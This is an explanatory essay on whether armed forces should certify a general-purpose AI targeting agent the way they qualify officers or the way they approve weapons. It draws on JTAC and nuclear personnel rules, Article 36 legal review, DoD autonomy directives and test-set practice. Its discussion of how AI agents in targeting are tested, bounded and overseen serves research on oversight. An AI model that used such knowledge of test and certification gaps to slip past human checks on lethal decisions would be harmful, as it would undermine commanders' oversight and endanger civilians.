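# Should a military certify a general-purpose AI agent as it qualifies people or as it approves weapons?

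## What is being certified, and why is an AI agent hard to place?

Certification is a decision by an authorised body, based on stated evidence, that a person or thing is fit for a stated purpose. Armed forces make such decisions in two main ways. They qualify people through training, examination and observed performance on the job, and they approve weapons through legal review, testing and an official's signature. A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), that pursues many kinds of goal by planning and using software tools over many steps. It doesn't fit neatly into either process because its work calls for judgment, as a person's does, but engineers build it, governments buy it, and a technician can copy it like any other file.

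Language models are already part of military operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran. Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use the platform, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

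### What a certificate settles

Certifying any person or thing means settling what they may do, what evidence is needed, and who is responsible if the decision was wrong. The plate in a lift gives a maximum load, based on an engineer's calculations and an inspector's test. If the cable snaps under a permitted load, investigators will look to the manufacturer and the inspector rather than the passengers. A surgeon's licence is much less specific. It names a field of practice and leaves the decisions within that field to the surgeon, who also bears much of the blame when an operation goes wrong.

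According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a paper on building machines that behave ethically, a tool's certificate means that the tool works within designated parameters if its owner maintains it, and that its maker has dealt with the foreseeable risks. Certifying a person in a responsible position requires examining their understanding and skill, sometimes on a continuing basis.

The difference is how much anyone can write down beforehand. A bomb's fuze should stay safe until the bomb is clear of the aircraft, and then arm. An engineer can put that in a specification, test a few hundred fuzes and count the failures, because the specification defines a failure. An officer deciding whether to bomb a bridge with a market at one end has no such specification. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion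 to the military advantage the attacker expects, but it gives no ratio. The officer has to use judgment, which means deciding what to do where no rule or specification settles the answer in advance. A military trusts officers with these decisions because nobody could write the answers down. It can only choose its officers carefully, train them, watch them work and punish the serious failures.

The law of armed conflict makes the same distinction. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) observes that the law treats a weapon as lawful or unlawful in itself, and so regulates its design and capabilities. A combatant may act lawfully one day and unlawfully the next, so the law regulates combatants' behaviour, through training and accountability.

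Both approaches are hard to apply to machines that act on their own. Engineers certify a system against a specification, but according to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the field did not yet know how to write one for an autonomous system, let alone certify against it. Examining a machine as if it were a person raises a different problem, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) illustrates with pilots. A licence tests some qualities and assumes others. A pilot can notice an odd sound or vibration that never came up in the simulator, and strongly wants not to die in a crash. Software that passes the same examination may lack both that ability and that motive.

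### Three candidates for one staff

A headquarters staff that plans air strikes might have three candidates waiting for approval. One is a captain who wants to serve as a targeting officer. A targeting officer reads intelligence reports, judges which sites are lawful and worthwhile targets, proposes them to the commander and drafts the strike orders.

Another is a loitering munition, a small flying weapon that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target of the right type, then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which Crootof lists among the autonomous weapons already in service, attacks enemy radar emitters this way.

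The remaining candidate is an AI agent that reads the reports, proposes targets and drafts strike orders for a commander to sign. This makes it a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or proposes military decisions but does not itself release a weapon.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a real product roughly like this hypothetical agent, and on continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who are supposed to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

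### How the agent works, and how well

The agent's core is a model, a very large mathematical function that developers have fitted to enormous amounts of text. It takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop and gives it standing instructions in plain language and a set of tools, such as a search of the reports database, a map service and a blank strike order.

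Suppose a planner asks for targets that would slow the enemy's resupply across a river. The software places the request after the standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The model outputs a request to search the reports for traffic near two bridges. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes the longer text back. The model then outputs a request for recent imagery of the northern bridge, and on the next turn a request for the list of protected sites nearby. About thirty turns later, it outputs a draft order with a paragraph of reasons, and the loop stops.

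That sequence resulted from the instructions, the request and the contents of the reports; nobody programmed it. A different early report could have led the agent to propose the other bridge, or nothing at all. Engineers call everything that fixes an agent's behaviour its configuration: the model version, the instructions, the tools, the memory and the permissions. With different instructions and tools, the same model will process leave requests or write code. There is therefore no natural answer to what the model alone may do, though the same question is easy to answer for a fuze.

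As of late 2026, these agents are very good at some long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures them by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of the longest tasks an agent should complete with a given reliability, often 50%, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. According to an account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

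Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Models are weaker at judgment partly because developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

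Reliability matters here as much as task length, since no commander would accept a staff officer who gets half the orders right. Faisal cites a rough calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own staff's use of AI. In that calculation, requiring 80% reliability on real assignments shrinks the horizon to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind.

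None of these are targeting tasks, so the evidence for the example is indirect. But proposing a target looks more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, because no automatic check can confirm that the bridge was worth hitting or that the harm at the market was acceptable. A high coding score is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent would do the part of the captain's job that calls for judgment.

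### Which candidate does the agent resemble?

The agent's work resembles the captain's. Both take in messy material in ordinary language, handle unforeseen requests, and give the same commander a recommendation with reasons. The worst mistake for either would be a plausible proposal based on a misread report.

The agent resembles a munition in its origins and legal standing. A company builds it under contract and ships it with a version number. It has no rank, career or liberty to lose, so a court martial could not punish it. Every copy has the same flaws, and an enemy who tampers with one copy has learned how to tamper with the others.

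Some of the agent's features are found in neither people nor weapons. A captain is one person, but a headquarters can run four hundred copies of the agent at once, each on a different problem, and an update can change all of them overnight. Fuel, sensors and warhead size limit the damage a munition can do, while the main limit on the agent is a list of permissions that an administrator can edit.

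### Crootof's four comparisons

Lawyers were debating this kind of misfit before language models were useful. Crootof wrote in 2018 about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The agent on the example staff is not such a weapon, but her argument still applies to it because the argument depends on a machine's capacity for independent and therefore partly unpredictable action. An agent has considerable capacity for such action whether or not it controls a weapon.

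Crootof first shows that the legal answer can depend on the comparison chosen. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. If an autonomous system counts as a weapon, it passes, because an operator can use it in a way that respects this rule, for instance where only enemy radars are within reach. But if it counts as a combatant, the systems of 2018 fail, because they could not make the distinction themselves, as the law expects a soldier to. Crootof also points out that both sides of the debate switch comparisons when it suits them. Campaigners for a ban describe killer robots as soldiers who cannot obey the law, then propose to ban them as weapons, as states did with blinding lasers. Their opponents call the systems ordinary weapons, then praise them as soldiers who never get tired or angry.

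Comparing the agent to a **weapon** understates what it does on its own. Its behaviour depends partly on its surroundings, so a reviewer can clear it only for conditions close to those of the tests. That restriction is manageable in outer space, where conditions vary little, but hard to apply to a land vehicle that might go anywhere. Legal review also depends on someone noticing and assessing any significant change before the altered weapon is fielded, and a system that learns in use may drift from the version the reviewer approved. Crootof suggests short deployments, scheduled re-evaluation with a reset, or a ban on learning in the field.

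The **combatant** comparison errs the other way. Military training is designed for recruits who have common sense, can apply general rules to new situations, and have the basic morality that comes from growing up among other people. Punishment requires someone who can suffer it. Engineers can also rewrite an autonomous system in a way no army can rewrite a soldier, operators can switch it to a mode in which humans make the decisions, and hackers can take it over completely. Crootof called algorithms famously inflexible, which no longer fairly describes a model that can act on a new instruction in plain English, but her point about morality does not depend on that description.

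**Child soldiers** resemble autonomous weapons in that they act independently and may be unable to form the intent that a war crime requires. But the law bans their use mainly to protect the children, and software needs no such protection. The ban also makes a commander who uses child soldiers a criminal from the start, and no equivalent ban exists for autonomous weapons.

**Animals** come closest, in Crootof's view. Handlers use training to curb an animal's independence, and they limit its use because it is unpredictable. She describes how Soviet forces in the Second World War trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers practised with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, but the German tanks ran on gasoline, and in battle the dogs sought out the diesel smell they knew. A test can mislead in the same way if it differs from the battlefield in one detail nobody considered.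 Animals are little help as a source of rules, though, because there is little written law on them. In a shorter version for Just Security, Crootof remarks that trying to apply a law of animal combatants only exposes its absence.

Each of the four comparisons also likens the agent to something with a single body. Crootof describes a hypothetical network of sensors, drones and central "brains" in which no single component would greatly concern a weapons reviewer, but which together would amount to a new means of waging war. The example staff is a small version of this. If the agent drafts an order and the munition carries it out, reviewers could soundly approve each one and still not examine the combination.

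Crootof concludes that states need new law covering legal review, training and accountability. Others whom she cites disagree. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, would rather hold every weapon strictly to the existing law of war than write special rules for each new technology. Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman argue that it matters little whether the actor on the battlefield is a "who" or a "what", provided it performs well under the law. Their argument is sensible, but it assumes that someone can measure that performance, and judgment is hard to measure.

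Crootof acknowledges that the right comparison can change with the question. A self-driving truck may count as a vehicle when the issue is the speed limit and as a driver when it is who pays for a crash. A military could likewise treat the agent as a munition when it checks the software version and as a captain when it checks the agent's reasoning.

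## How does a military decide that a person may be trusted with force?

Armed forces already have routines for checking a captain's reasoning. They vet a candidate, send them to school, sign off a list of tasks one by one, test the candidate and watch them work. A commander then grants authority, usually in writing, to do a particular job, and that authority lapses unless the holder keeps qualifying for it.

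Three American schemes show how a military makes this decision. The first qualifies Navy officers of the deck, who run a warship on the captain's behalf for a few hours at a time and keep it clear of other ships. The second qualifies joint terminal attack controllers (JTACs), who are usually on the ground near the fighting. They direct pilots who are attacking targets close to friendly troops and clear them to release their weapons. The third, the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Navy and JTAC schemes mostly test skill, while the PRP mostly tests character.

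### Selection and vetting

Vetting starts with grounds for refusal. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) bars conscientious objectors from serving as JTACs, along with people who lack a security clearance, depend on drugs or alcohol, or cannot do the job because of proceedings under military law. These rules exclude people whom a commander couldn't rely on, however well they did in training.

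The PRP goes much further. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official reads the candidate's security investigation and personnel file, medical staff screen the health records, and the candidate takes a drug test. The official then interviews each candidate in person, and may not combine the interview with a routine briefing for new arrivals. The official looks for qualities including emotional stability, integrity, sound judgment and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and decides by weighing the evidence rather than adding up a score.

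The military vets people more deeply if they could do more damage. Bomber pilots and missile crews have access to nuclear weapons and technical knowledge of them, so they hold "critical" positions and need eligibility for top-secret information. A crane operator who moves a weapon without knowing how it works holds a "controlled" position and needs only secret-level eligibility. A clerk or cook in the same unit who has no access to the weapons doesn't need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

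### Schooling and signed-off tasks

JTAC trainees first learn what different aircraft and weapons can do, how weather and jamming affect them, and how to keep aircraft out of the path of friendly artillery. They must score at least 80% on a written test for each classroom topic. They then practise controls. NATO's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018) defines a control as at least one live or simulated aircraft attacking a surface target under the trainee's direction. The aircraft need not drop anything.

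An instructor stands beside the trainee during every control and must be able to take over. To qualify, the trainee needs at least 12 successful controls across a prescribed range of conditions, including attacks by day and by night and at least one in which someone elsewhere helps to locate or mark the target. One control can meet several requirements, but a trainee can count at most two controls per target from one briefing, which makes it harder to fill a logbook with near-identical runs.

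The Air Force sets its minimums by category instead of giving a total:

| | NATO | U.S. Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Controls needed at first | 12, at least six with live aircraft | Minimums in 18 categories, including two controls with live weapons |
| Controls needed to stay current | 12 every 12 months, with no gap over six months | Minimums in 15 categories every six months, including one with live weapons |
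| Recurring evaluation | Every 18 months | Every 18 months |
| After a long lapse | Loss of certification after more than 24 months unqualified | Repeat of all tasks under an instructor after 24 months |

A school cannot always provide these conditions, since bad weather may ground the aircraft. In that case it sends the trainee's new unit a letter listing what is missing and why. Under the Air Force's rules, the unit has 60 days to fill the gaps, which can be extended once by 30 days, before the commander considers moving the trainee to other work.

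The Navy does something similar with a booklet called a Personnel Qualification Standard, which lists what a trainee must know and do for a particular watch. Someone who already holds the qualification signs each item after hearing the trainee explain it or seeing the trainee do it.

Nobody can rehearse every attack or every near-collision, so both schemes use a sample that concentrates on conditions likely to cause trouble. The instructor then assumes that someone who can manage a night attack and a laser-guided attack can also manage a laser-guided attack at night, which is usually a reasonable assumption about a person.

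### Boards and check missions

When the booklet is complete, a Navy trainee typically faces an oral board, with members such as officers who already hold a watch qualification, training staff and the trainee's own superior. They choose the questions and may ask the trainee to demonstrate equipment. For the engineering officer of the watch, who runs the ship's propulsion plant, the captain personally leads the board, according to a training slide in the Federation of American Scientists' *Watchstander Qualifications*. Unlike a written exam, an oral board can follow up on a weak answer. If a trainee recites the procedure for a steering failure too smoothly, a board member can add a tanker half a mile ahead to the scenario and ask again.

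JTACs take a written exam and a check mission, which the U.S. Air Force (2023) describes in a companion manual on evaluation. The written exam is closed book and has 50 questions, with a pass mark of 80%. The question bank must be large enough to make four exams with no question in common. Anyone who fails must wait at least 24 hours and then take a different version.

For the check mission, an evaluator watches the controller plan and run an attack, with live aircraft or in an approved simulator, and grades 25 areas. If the evaluator has to step in to keep the mission from failing, the controller gets an unsatisfactory grade. One unsatisfactory grade in any area fails the evaluation, however well the controller does in the others. In areas marked critical, NATO also fails a controller for a grade of "qualified minus".

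Evaluators also have discretion, and can fail someone for several mediocre grades even if none was unsatisfactory. In this system, experienced people assess judgment by watching less experienced people use it. The quality of evaluators therefore matters, and NATO requires a year as a qualified controller before someone may instruct, then a year as an instructor before they may evaluate.

### Supervised practice and a specific authority

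The Air Force requires a long period of supervised practice between school and the check mission. A new controller has 180 days at the unit to progress from static exercises to moving ones and then to full missions. At least four of the exercises must be full missions, and the controller has to succeed at one before moving to the next phase. Naval officers likewise spend time in junior roles on the bridge, such as conning officer, who gives the steering and engine orders, while a qualified officer of the deck remains in charge.

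A commander then grants authority for a named job only. JTACs carry their training records and their commander's letter of designation to each new posting. Teaching and evaluating each require another designation. In the Navy, an officer of the deck needs a separate qualification to command the ship, as the U.S. Navy's *Surface Warfare Officers (SWO) (111X) Requirements for Command of Surface Ships* explains.

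A military can also grant authority provisionally. The Department of Defense lets some people begin nuclear duty before their latest background investigation is complete, provided they have passed every other check. Their access passes show that their certification is interim. Two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team, so each works with someone the department has fully vetted.

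### Renewal and removal

Skills fade, so JTACs have to practice directing attacks on a schedule. Missing some of this practice leads only to narrow restrictions. For example, a controller whose night practice is out of date needs supervision after dark but may still direct attacks alone in daylight. The Air Force does not allow two consecutive controller evaluations in a simulator, and a commander can order a check with almost no notice to see how people perform without preparation. A controller may not work within 12 hours of drinking alcohol, regardless of how recent their last evaluation was.

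The U.S. Air Force sends only current controllers abroad and then treats them as current until they return. It also bans evaluations in combat zones, for the good practical reason that an evaluator would be a distraction during a battle. But this means that a controller's longest period without a formal check could come while they are directing real attacks.

The PRP relies more on watching people continuously than on scheduled tests. Certifying officials must observe their people often, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators also repeat the background check every five years. If a doubt arises, the official can suspend someone from nuclear duty for three months at a time, up to a year, without starting formal removal. That gives doctors or investigators time to find out what happened.

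A second official must approve formal removal. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the mandatory grounds, which include drug trafficking, failed alcohol treatment, loss of a security clearance and the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability. The certifying official must give reasons in writing. The Army and Navy accept a written rebuttal, while the Air Force allows only a request for reconsideration by a higher authority. Reinstatement is possible once the problem is resolved. Someone removed for alcohol use disorder, for example, must first complete treatment and a year of aftercare and receive a favourable psychological evaluation.

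A JTAC who fails a check mission goes back to working under an instructor. After two failures in a row, the commander considers retraining them for another job, returning them to their old one or discharging them.

### The layers around the individual

Militaries use other safeguards in addition to individual qualification. Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe them in *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military* (2023), an essay for TIME. Qualified people still get tired, bored or stressed, so the services give them checklists and standard procedures. Units have to qualify as well. Before an aircraft carrier deploys, the ship and its air wing must show that they can operate together, because good pilots and a good deck crew may still work badly as a team.

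Some decisions stay with a more senior person. Probasco and Murdick give the example of a naval officer who has authority to release weapons but must still ask the captain before launching certain types. The captain may know that a launch could escalate a conflict, or that the fleet is running short of that missile.

Legal training and military discipline apply to all these jobs. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 oblige states to include the law of war in military instruction. A JTAC's task list can't cover every target, but a controller who knows the law has grounds to withhold clearance when the building under attack turns out to be a clinic. Discipline enforces the rules. Someone who disobeys a lawful order or neglects a duty can face a court martial, which is one reason a captain can sleep while a 24-year-old is in charge of the bridge.

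Probasco and Murdick want civilian life to borrow from this system by qualifying the people who use AI rather than the AI itself. Only vetted and trained users would have access to potentially dangerous systems. For some uses, such as designing biological agents, each user might need a personal identifier similar to a driver's licence number. Organisations could need qualifications too, and only specifically authorised people would make the most consequential decisions. Probasco and Murdick accept that this would add bureaucracy, keep some people out and not stop every bad actor, and they want engineers to keep making the technology safer.

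In the example of the headquarters staff, the commander would know from their scheme which officers may use the targeting agent, but not whether the agent's proposals deserve trust. A qualified user might catch some of the agent's mistakes, but only with the time and information to check the proposals.

### Expired certificates in the Pacific

In the summer of 2017, two American destroyers based in Japan, the *Fitzgerald* and the *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, killing seventeen sailors. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Navy concluded both collisions were avoidable and stemmed from failures of leadership aboard.

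The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already warned about training in that fleet. That September, GAO testified that 37% of the warfare certifications held by Japan-based cruiser and destroyer crews had expired as of June, more than five times the share in its May 2015 report. These certifications apply to whole crews and cover areas such as seamanship and air warfare. Navy Times' *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (2017) reported that more than two-thirds of the lapsed certifications had been expired for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

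This happened because the Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas since 2006 and demand for them was high. The schedules of the ships in Japan included no dedicated training periods, so crews trained under way or in the short gaps between voyages.

GAO's figures show that the Navy kept sending ships to sea after their certificates expired. An expired certificate doesn't prove that a crew has lost its skills, and the figures don't show that the lapsed crews were worse than others. But renewal protects people only if a lapse has consequences, and the commanders who would have had to hold these ships back were also under pressure to keep them at sea.

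### How good were the qualified officers?

After the collisions, the Navy tested 164 newly qualified officers of the deck in bridge simulators between January and March 2018. All were on their first tour and had qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. The Navy chose them at random, and *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Dearth, 2019) reports that they came from 61 ships.

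Only 27 of the 164 finished with "no concerns". Examiners had "some concerns" about 108 and "significant concerns" about 29, according to an internal message reported in Navy Times' *Troubling US Navy review finds widespread shortfalls in basic seamanship* (2018). They therefore had at least some concerns about 84%, and the margin of error for a random sample of this size is about six percentage points. Many struggled to act decisively when a collision was imminent. The review found that many could not show critical thinking and decision-making skills in dangerous situations, according to Stars and Stripes' *Glaring deficiencies and decision paralysis*.

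Vice Admiral Richard Brown, who ordered the checks, pointed out that they covered the Navy's most junior qualified officers. The Washington Times (2018) reported that captains had tried to send their "most seasoned" people instead, and the Navy refused. The results are therefore weak evidence about experienced officers. "Some concerns" is also a broad category, and performance in a simulator may differ from performance on a ship. Still, each of these officers already had permission to run a real bridge, and the results are much more believable because captains couldn't choose who was tested.

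The checks suggest that the qualification was weak evidence of skill, particularly of judgment under pressure. GAO's *Navy Readiness*, a follow-up on the Navy's training reforms, partly explains why. The Navy had given captains no standard criteria for qualifying officers to drive ships, so qualified officers varied significantly in experience and competence.

GAO also found that the Navy would have difficulty telling whether its reforms worked. By July 2019 it had assessed 38 more officers, from three courses, and found them no more proficient than those assessed in 2018, according to Navy Times. The group was small, and the Navy was still adding training. But officials planned to end the spot checks after 2021, and other assessments would not begin until fiscal year 2024. Senior officers told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to learn whether the new training had produced captains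 who handled ships better, because ensigns take about that long to reach command.

### The missile officers at Malmstrom

Cheating can also make an examination worthless. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. By the end of the month it had taken 92 officers off launch duty, nearly half of the base's launch crews. Some had cheated, and others had known about the cheating and not reported it. The Air Force later removed nine commanders from their posts.

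Most of the officers who cheated probably didn't need the answers to pass. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said they wanted perfect scores because commanders were using the results to decide promotions. Once commanders began ranking officers by a test designed to find gaps in knowledge, a score of 95% looked like a failure, and commanders could no longer tell from the results what their crews knew.

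The JTAC rules on separate question papers would make it harder to share answers, though they wouldn't remove the motive to do so. An observed mission is harder to fake than a written test, but it requires an evaluator's time and often an aircraft.

The character checks failed as well. Missile crew members hold critical positions under the PRP, so officials had already vetted these officers for integrity. The programme also required them to report colleagues whose conduct raised doubts. The Air Force instead discovered the cheating through an investigation into illegal drugs.

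## How does a military decide that a weapon may be used?

A military approves a weapon through legal review, testing and sign-off, mostly before the weapon enters service. The approval covers every copy built to the same design.

The loitering munition in the headquarters example would take this route. Suppose that, like the Harpy, it attacks radars by diving into any transmitter whose signal matches one in its library. Its software picks the transmitter, so it is an autonomous weapon system. The US military would need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formally developing it, and again before fielding it.

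### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, so a new way of using an old weapon may need a review. It applies to buyers as well as makers, so a state that imports a weapon can't rely solely on the exporter's legal review.

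The reviewer, usually a military lawyer with technical advisers, first checks whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon. Treaties prohibit biological weapons, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. Many states have joined treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States has joined neither, so two allies can review the same weapon and reach different conclusions. No treaty specifically bans a munition that searches for and attacks radars.

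Some general rules apply to every weapon. It must not cause unnecessary suffering, which is suffering that brings no military advantage. For example, a shell with plastic fragments that don't show up on X-rays stops people no better than a steel one, but makes their wounds much harder for surgeons to treat. A weapon must also be able to hit a chosen military target. Lawyers often cite Germany's V-2 rocket as one that couldn't, because it could hit London but not a particular factory there. The Protocol also forbids widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, though the United States does not consider itself bound by that rule.

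Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, because almost any weapon can be used illegally and considering every possible misuse would force them to reject even the rifle. Their decision therefore depends heavily on how the developer describes that use. An army that wants to use a radar-seeking munition against air defences in an empty desert needs a much narrower approval than one that plans to send it over a busy port, where merchant ships have radars too. The reviewer can also attach conditions, such as a ban on use near towns.

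Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. No international body checks the results, and governments rarely publish them. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but researchers know of only about twenty states worldwide that review weapons regularly. Others may do so without disclosing it. Many states buy their weapons abroad and perhaps assume that the seller has reviewed them.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It has still reviewed its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy. Other treaties and customary law on weapons bind it, and a government can hardly obey those rules without checking what it buys. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of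 war. Because Article 36 doesn't bind the United States, the Pentagon could narrow this procedure without breaching the Protocol.

### When software chooses the target

A legal reviewer can learn most of what matters about a rifle from its calibre, its accuracy and the wounds it causes, because the soldier holding it has to tell a combatant from a civilian. In a munition that targets air-defence radars, software does part of the soldier's job by distinguishing those radars from other transmitters. The reviewer therefore needs test data, because a blueprint won't show how often the software mistakes an airport's radar for a military one.

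In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, sets out a review method to address this problem. The reviewer still checks the weapon against the traditional rules, but also identifies which functions regulated by the law of war the machine would perform in place of a person. For each of these, the reviewer works out what the law requires and looks for evidence that the machine can meet those requirements in the planned conditions.

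This method would treat the munition's flight to the search area as mainly an engineering matter and its recognition of a lawful target as a legal one. Suppose tests show that the software recognises military radars reliably in open country but sometimes confuses them with civilian ones near a city. The reviewer could restrict the munition to areas where intelligence officers have found no civilian transmitters, so that people, rather than the software, rule out civilian radars.

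Weighing civilian harm is harder to delegate to a munition. The munition cannot judge whether destroying a radar beside a clinic justifies the harm to civilians, and no test could score that judgment, because the law sets no ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. The commander has to make the judgment before launch, based on what is likely to be in the area when the munition arrives. This is easier to predict when the flight is short and the area is small.

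Copeland's approach seems right for a machine that does some of a soldier's work, but it leaves the lawyer dependent on the tester. The law of war sets no acceptable error rate for recognising a target, so somebody has to choose a standard, perhaps the performance of a competent soldier in the same conditions. Most of the data may also come from the company that wants to sell the weapon. Involving the lawyer during design helps, because there is still time to tell the engineers what to measure.

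### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental tests show whether a design meets its specification. Engineers, who often work for the manufacturer, might check in a laboratory that the munition's receiver detects a signal of a given strength, then fly the munition on a range. Failures at this stage are useful because there is still time to fix them.

Operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use the weapon to accomplish a realistic mission against an enemy who fights back. A munition might pass every laboratory test and then fail an operational one because soldiers in winter gloves can't work the launcher's touchscreen. By law, major American weapons programmes can't move to full production until they complete these tests. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that someone outside the armed services would judge the results.

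Software that learns from data needs additional precautions. In a conventional weapon, engineers write the decision rules and can read them. A machine-learning system derives its rules from patterns in training data, and it may do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore divides the data into four sets:

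| Data set | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking its learning and adjusting its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model in a way that developers and testers can compare | Yes |
| Independent test | Checking performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | No |

The independent set can't share any examples with the others. It must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for misleading inputs. For the munition, testers might record a radar model that the developers never had, change the settings on a familiar one, or add a decoy. They should also enlarge the set over time. The Air Force requires separate question papers for its attack controllers for a similar reason, and the Malmstrom cheating shows the risk of candidates knowing the answers.

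Testers have to evaluate the model together with the rest of the weapon and the people using it, not just by itself. Engineers may need to compress a model to fit the small processor inside a munition, for example, and the compressed version may behave differently. Even training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the specific trained model that was tested.

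Under the manual, testers measure how often the system does its assigned task correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They also assess whether people find it usable, and may take cognitive and physiological measurements of the operators. Testing has to keep up with new versions of the model and continue after the weapon enters service.

These procedures focus on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as radar recordings marked with the type of radar. The department considers this the most mature area for operational testing. The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The department intends to add them when suitable test procedures mature.

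### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its fiscal 2027 request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

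The services have their own test agencies, so operational testing will continue, but each agency belongs to a service that may badly want the weapon to pass. Under Directive 3000.09, the central office sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides when a changed weapon needs further operational testing. It has fewer people to do this while the Pentagon is trying to field autonomous weapons faster.

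### Which weapons count as autonomous?

Directive 3000.09 adds rules for weapons with autonomous functions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the January 2023 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A radar-hunting munition designed in the 1980s can therefore count as autonomous while a new drone that uses AI extensively does not.

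| Category | Who selects the target? | Example | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A homing missile fired at a chosen tank | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, with an operator able to stop it | A ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without such supervision | The weapon | A munition that searches for any radar of a given type | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic uses against equipment |

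A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to an operator, determine when to fire and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator chooses which individual targets or "specific target groups" to attack. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not all tanks of a particular model, which is why the radar-hunting munition counts as autonomous.

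Battlefields can blur this distinction. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, so the formation the operator selected no longer exists. If the drones now search for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it, it's unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers the attack, and the directive's examples don't settle the question.

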